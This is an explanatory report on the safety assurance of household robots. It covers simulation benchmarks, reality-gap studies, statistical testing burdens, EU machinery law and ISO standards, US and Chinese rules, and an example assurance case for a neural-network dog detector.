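Adding HRIBench's simulated data to a robot model's training raised its success on three physical tasks from 10% to 43%. The data is therefore useful, but this doesn't show that the simulated people are realistic. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) compared models of human behaviour for motorway driving and handovers. It found that how closely a model resembled real people did not consistently predict how well robots performed after training with it. Similarly, the most realistic model is probably not always the best one for testing. Testers need realistic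 simulated people to estimate how often something goes wrong, but a perfect imitation of ordinary lunches would include very few falls, so they also need difficult simulated people to find out what can go wrong.

### Simulated breakdowns

A robot's own parts can also fail. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) presents FailBench, a household simulator that can make a joint go limp, add noise to a sensor or weaken a gripper during a task. The aim is to choose movements that do little harm if something breaks, such as carrying hot water to one side of a person instead of over their lap.

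So far the researchers have evaluated only objects dropped on a table. For each of four robot arm paths, they estimated the expected harm from the positions of the objects below, then simulated the path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop. The estimate was about right for two paths, but the simulated harm was roughly 10 times the estimate for the third and 13 times for the fourth. With only about 15 drops per path, chance may explain some of the gap. The estimate also ignores where an object rolls or bounces after it lands, which matters for a bowl of soup.

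### How well does simulation predict reality?

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys its causes and remedies. Researchers often measure the gap by running the same robot programs in simulation and in reality, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

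| Study | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* (2026) | Eight robot programs, in a simulator that is itself a neural network | 0.989 |
| *H2RBench* (2026) | Four training methods on four tasks, using robot data only | 0.971 |
| *H2RBench* | The same, with human demonstrations added | 0.894 |
| *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) | One program picking up different objects | 0.72 |

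The correlations near 1 are good evidence that developers can use simulation to choose between robot programs, but much weaker evidence about safety. A simulator that showed half the true number of collisions for every robot would still correlate perfectly with reality. These studies also scored how well robots handled objects, not how often or how hard they hit people.

Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* combines a small set of paired real and simulated trials with many more simulated ones, and corrects for the difference between simulated and real results. In the experiment where the two had a correlation of 0.72, this method needed over 25% fewer real trials. The correlation was low in another setting, and a simulator that predicts real results poorly can't reduce the number of real trials much.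 If a 25% reduction applied to the 300,000 harmless deliveries needed to show a collision rate below one in 100,000, the robot would still have to make 225,000 real deliveries.

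## What must a maker show before such a robot may be sold?

Before a robot goes on sale, European law requires its maker to identify the hazards, reduce the risks and document how the robot meets a list of general safety requirements. The law doesn't set a number of deliveries that the robot must first complete without causing harm. For most machines, the maker checks compliance itself, and authorities can ask for the documents later. From 20 January 2027, the requirements will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive.

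### How law, standards and risk assessment fit together

The Regulation requires the maker to prevent contact with moving parts that could cause an accident, or to fit guards or protective devices. The machine must be stable enough not to overturn, and it must not drop what it is holding if it loses power or its network connection. These requirements are broad, with no force limit in newtons and no separation distance.

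The numbers come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then publishes a reference to each standard in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows such a standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another solution but must then show in the technical file that it meets the requirements.

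There are three types of standard. Type A covers principles for all machinery, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment. Type B covers one aspect of safety, such as ISO 13855 on how fast people approach a machine. Type C covers one kind of machine and takes precedence where it differs from the others. In a notice on its own, similar rules, the UK government (2026) notes that following a type A standard alone doesn't give a full presumption of conformity. A maker therefore needs more than a careful risk assessment.

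The risk assessment determines which requirements apply and what the maker must do to meet them. Safety engineers reduce risks in a fixed order. To prevent a collision with the dog, they would first make the robot slower or lighter, then add a scanner and a protective stop, and only then put a warning in the manual.

Under the Regulation, the assessment must also cover planned software updates and any intended change in the robot's behaviour as it becomes more autonomous. The maker must take into account that consumers know less about machinery than professionals do. The robot must be safe in its intended use and in conditions the maker can reasonably foresee, including "readily predictable human behaviour", which surely covers a person grabbing the robot's arm for balance.

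### What a performance level demands

Safeguards can break down. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from a to e by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not work when needed. The examples use the levels that IBF Solutions lists as usual or default for industrial robots.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in this many years of continuous use | Factory example |
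|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1–11 | – |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11–38 | Safety functions of very weak robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38–114 | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114–1,140 | Protective stop, speed limit |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140–11,400 | – |

To claim a level, engineers add up the failure rates of every part from the sensor to the motor's power switch. They must also show how many faults the system itself detects and whether one cause could disable two parts at once. The previous factory standards generally required level d and a category 3 structure, in which no single fault disables the safety function. TIAGo's 20 cm rule would not meet that requirement because it is part of the robot's control program.

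If 82,000 robots ran all day at the highest failure rate that level d permits, a protective stop would fail about twice a day in the fleet. A failure would hurt someone only if they were in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

The required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often someone is exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it. Under ISO 13849-1, a hazard that could seriously injure a person who is often nearby requires level d if the person can get out of the way, and level e if they would struggle to. The same arm may therefore need a stop about ten times as reliable when it works beside someone who can't push their wheelchair back. A home-robot maker who copied the factory default could choose a level one step too low.

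A performance level describes how reliably a safeguard works as designed, but the design may be inadequate. For example, a scanner with level e still misses a dachshund below its beam. A neural network can also fail to detect a black dog without any part failing, so engineers can't calculate how often this will happen from the failure rates of electronic parts.

### What changed for factories

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the blanket requirement with a default level for almost every safety function. Designers can depart from a default only after a more thorough and more heavily documented risk assessment. Very weak robots now have their own class with lower requirements. The contact limits and separation rules from ISO/TS 15066 are now part of this full standard.

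Every industrial robot application must have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second, and by default this function must meet performance level d. The TIAGo robot has the same speed limit, but no code enforces it.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added both parts of the standard to the Official Journal's list on 7 September 2026, 19 months after ISO published them. The listing is under the old directive, and the Commission will repeal the whole list on 20 January 2027, 135 days after adding the standard. After that, makers will keep the presumption of conformity only if the standard is listed under the Machinery Regulation.

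IBF Solutions reports that a copyright dispute had made the listing uncertain. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards, which the standards bodies normally sell. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 starts at $244 in the United States, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Its second part alone has more than 250 pages, so few people outside the industry are likely to check what compliance means.

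The previous edition dated from 2011. Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group responsible for the standard and also works for the robot maker Universal Robots, told Control Design that automation was advancing "at lightning speed" and that standards had to keep pace. Robot makers have expertise the group needs, but they also have a commercial interest in the requirements it sets.

### What the home standard covers

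Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a public draft of the next edition. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval.

The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots, but not toys, medical devices, cleaning robots, lawnmowers or anything faster than 20 km/h. It separates collisions from physical contact that is part of the robot's job, and defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits. A maker could therefore allow a robot to guide a person's arm into a sleeve but not to bump their shoulder, and would have to assess the two kinds of contact separately.

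The draft devotes about two pages to collisions and one each to intended contact, object sensing, and autonomous decisions and actions. The binding annex on how reliable each safety function must be is 17 pages long because its methods are more mature. Engineers have calculated failure rates for decades, but they have no comparable method for a robot that misunderstands a request, such as one for a warm bath.

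In a footnote to its list of other standards, the draft requires designers who use the approach speeds in ISO 13855, or the body measurements in another standard, to consider whether the numbers suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". For example, a toddler might run at the robot faster than the assumed walking speed. The draft doesn't attach this footnote to ISO 13857, which sets distances that keep hands and feet out of hazard zones, although a toddler's hand fits through openings that would stop an adult's.

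A standard for humanoids is also being drafted, but only for industrial use. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes ISO 25785-1, a committee draft for robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft covers workplaces where public access is restricted, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. It excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so a humanoid like NEO would be outside its scope while someone was steering it remotely, even in a factory.

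The home draft covers instability while a robot stands, travels, carries a load or collides with something, but it gives stability control less than a page, which is little for a machine that falls when its controller fails. The Machinery Regulation is also awkward for humanoids because it requires a machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop. If the machine needs power while stopped, its control system must instead monitor and maintain the stop. This exception lets a humanoid stand still, but it doesn't help if the battery fails.

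Industrial and service robots may eventually share a more basic standard. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, still a working draft in April 2026, would set common requirements for both kinds, including robots for people of any age or ability.

### Does the law protect the dog?

The Machinery Regulation protects the health and safety of people and, "where appropriate", domestic animals. Protecting dogs is almost certainly appropriate for a robot sold for ordinary homes, so the maker's risk assessment should cover them.

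The detailed requirements give animals less protection. Protective devices must prevent "persons" from reaching moving parts, and the definition of a safety component refers only to the safety of persons. A sensor sold solely to protect dogs would therefore not count as a safety component.

The scope of the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 included domestic animals where appropriate, grouping them with property as "safety-related objects". The scope of the 2024 draft is "limited primarily to human safety" and doesn't mention animals. A maker could therefore follow the draft completely and still do little to protect pets. Because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, the maker would have to address risks to pets separately in the risk assessment.

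The maker could simply test whether the robot is at rest whenever it touches a dummy animal, and record the results in the technical file.

### Is a home robot a machine or an appliance?

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives washing machines, including those with Wi-Fi, as an example. A maker might argue that a humanoid with Wi-Fi that does the laundry is a household appliance too. But the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex that links its clauses to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that the standards committee expects the Regulation to cover at least some service robots. Makers need to settle this early because it determines which requirements they have to meet.

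Machines that need an independent check before sale include those in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, unless an independent body has already assessed that system separately. A robot whose neural network detects a dog and triggers the protective stop clearly needs the check if the network keeps learning in the home. It is less clear whether the robot needs the check if the maker trains the network once and then freezes it, because the network came from machine learning but no longer evolves.

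The rule gives makers a reason to keep neural networks out of safety functions. If a vision-language-action model moves the arm and a conventional scanner triggers the stop, the maker can argue that only the scanner performs a safety function. This design is sensible as long as the scanner detects everything it needs to.

### Why the AI rules for robots won't apply until 2028

The EU's AI Act sets additional requirements for high-risk AI. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the Act that applies directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP says that makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until then.

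The omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Software that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer performs a safety function. This exclusion might cover a language model that interprets requests for lunch. The definition still includes any component whose malfunction endangers people or property, which would cover danger to a dog only if the law treats the dog as property. A network that moves an arm near someone's face could therefore count as a safety component.

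*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the change remained contentious until late in the negotiations. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the industry group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption for machinery, while the consumer organisation BEUC warned that the agreement created "dangerous loopholes" and that the later rules could weaken existing safeguards.

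Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, make the trade unions' case. They imagine a forklift with AI-supported emergency braking that fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no usable record. They also object to relying on standards in the meantime, because a standard can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

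The industry reasonably argues that two overlapping sets of rules for one robot would add paperwork without necessarily making it safer. But a home robot that goes on sale in 2027 will reach households before the new AI requirements have to apply. EUROGIP notes that the effect of those requirements will depend on what the Commission writes. A useful test of the rules is whether they give the forklift driver, or someone whose robot has run over their dog, access to the record.

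### The United States and China

In the United States, a company can generally sell a home robot without government approval. It must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the Commission can then seek a recall. Robots sold as children's products or medical devices face stricter rules. For other robots, standards are mostly voluntary, although retailers, insurers and the risk of lawsuits push makers to follow them. These rules are relevant to NEO because 1X planned its first deliveries in the United States.

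China is considering mandatory standards specifically for humanoids. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a consultation on nine planned standards, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Their subjects include mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design, and the public can comment from 3 to 9 December. The consultation is about whether to draft these standards, so makers don't yet have force limits or test methods to follow.

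The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also ban designs that encourage emotional dependence. The confirmation rule would suit a robot that helps people dress, but the standard would need to allow for users who can't speak or press a button.

### Do any of these rules ask for a proof?

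The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 accepts evidence such as inspection, practical tests, measurements, observation during operation and examination of the software. Either model checking or a careful reading by an engineer could support the software examination. The EU doesn't require a model-checking result or a mathematical proof before a robot can be sold.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends formal methods for its more demanding levels, most strongly for the highest, SIL 4. A protective stop with performance level d corresponds to SIL 2. Makers therefore have little regulatory reason to pay for a formal proof unless they use a solution that the standards don't cover. A robot that varies its distance from the dog according to the dog's measured speed could be such a case.

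Requiring a proof for every home robot now would be a mistake, because makers would prove whatever their tools can handle and might neglect the sensors. But it would be reasonable to expect a proof for a braking rule, since the mathematics already exists.

### An assurance case for a learned dog detector

A maker can combine proofs, tests and field data in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the claim is that the robot drives into the household's dog less than once in ten years, and that a neural network detects the dog in camera images. The argument needs at least these parts:

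| Claim | Main evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if it detects the dog | Proof of the braking rule | The dog is faster than assumed |
| The brakes are as strong as the proof assumes | Measurements on dry and wet floors | Worn wheels or a heavy load |
| The code follows the proved rule | Simulated tests and a runtime monitor | A fault in the monitor |
| The stop circuit works when needed | Performance-level calculation | A fault that disables both channels |
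| The network detects the dog in time | Trials, simulation and field data | A dark coat, a blanket or an unfamiliar breed |

The network is the hardest part to verify. If the robot encounters the dog 20 times a day, it will do so 73,000 times in ten years, so the network may miss the dog at most about once in 73,000 encounters. By the same reasoning as for harmless deliveries, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 219,000 encounters without a miss.

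A second sensor does not reduce the testing needed. If a laser scanner catches nine out of ten dogs that the network misses, the network can miss up to one in 7,300, and about 22,000 encounters are enough to test it. But testers must also show that the scanner catches nine out of ten of those missed dogs, which may be the hardest to detect. That requires about 30 misses by the network, all caught by the scanner. At one miss in 7,300 encounters, collecting 30 takes about 219,000 encounters.

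Testers can get around this by deliberately causing misses, for example by hiding a dummy dog under a dark blanket. The argument then depends on whether these misses resemble the ones in real homes.

Field data can help check that. Whenever the scanner stops the robot for something the network hadn't detected, the robot can record a miss without anyone getting hurt. A fleet of 1,000 robots with 20 encounters a day each would collect 30 such records in about 11 days. These records would leave out the dogs that both sensors missed, so the maker also needs data from contact sensors and reports from owners. Authorities can use such data too, because the Machinery Regulation requires the Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks.

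If a software update replaces the network, the braking proof and the floor measurements remain valid, but the evidence about detection applies only to the old network. Legally, only a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new conformity assessment, so a maker who planned for regular updates might be able to replace the dog detector without a new assessment. A good assurance case would therefore set its own condition for each update, such as repeating all the staged trials and releasing the new network to a few homes first.
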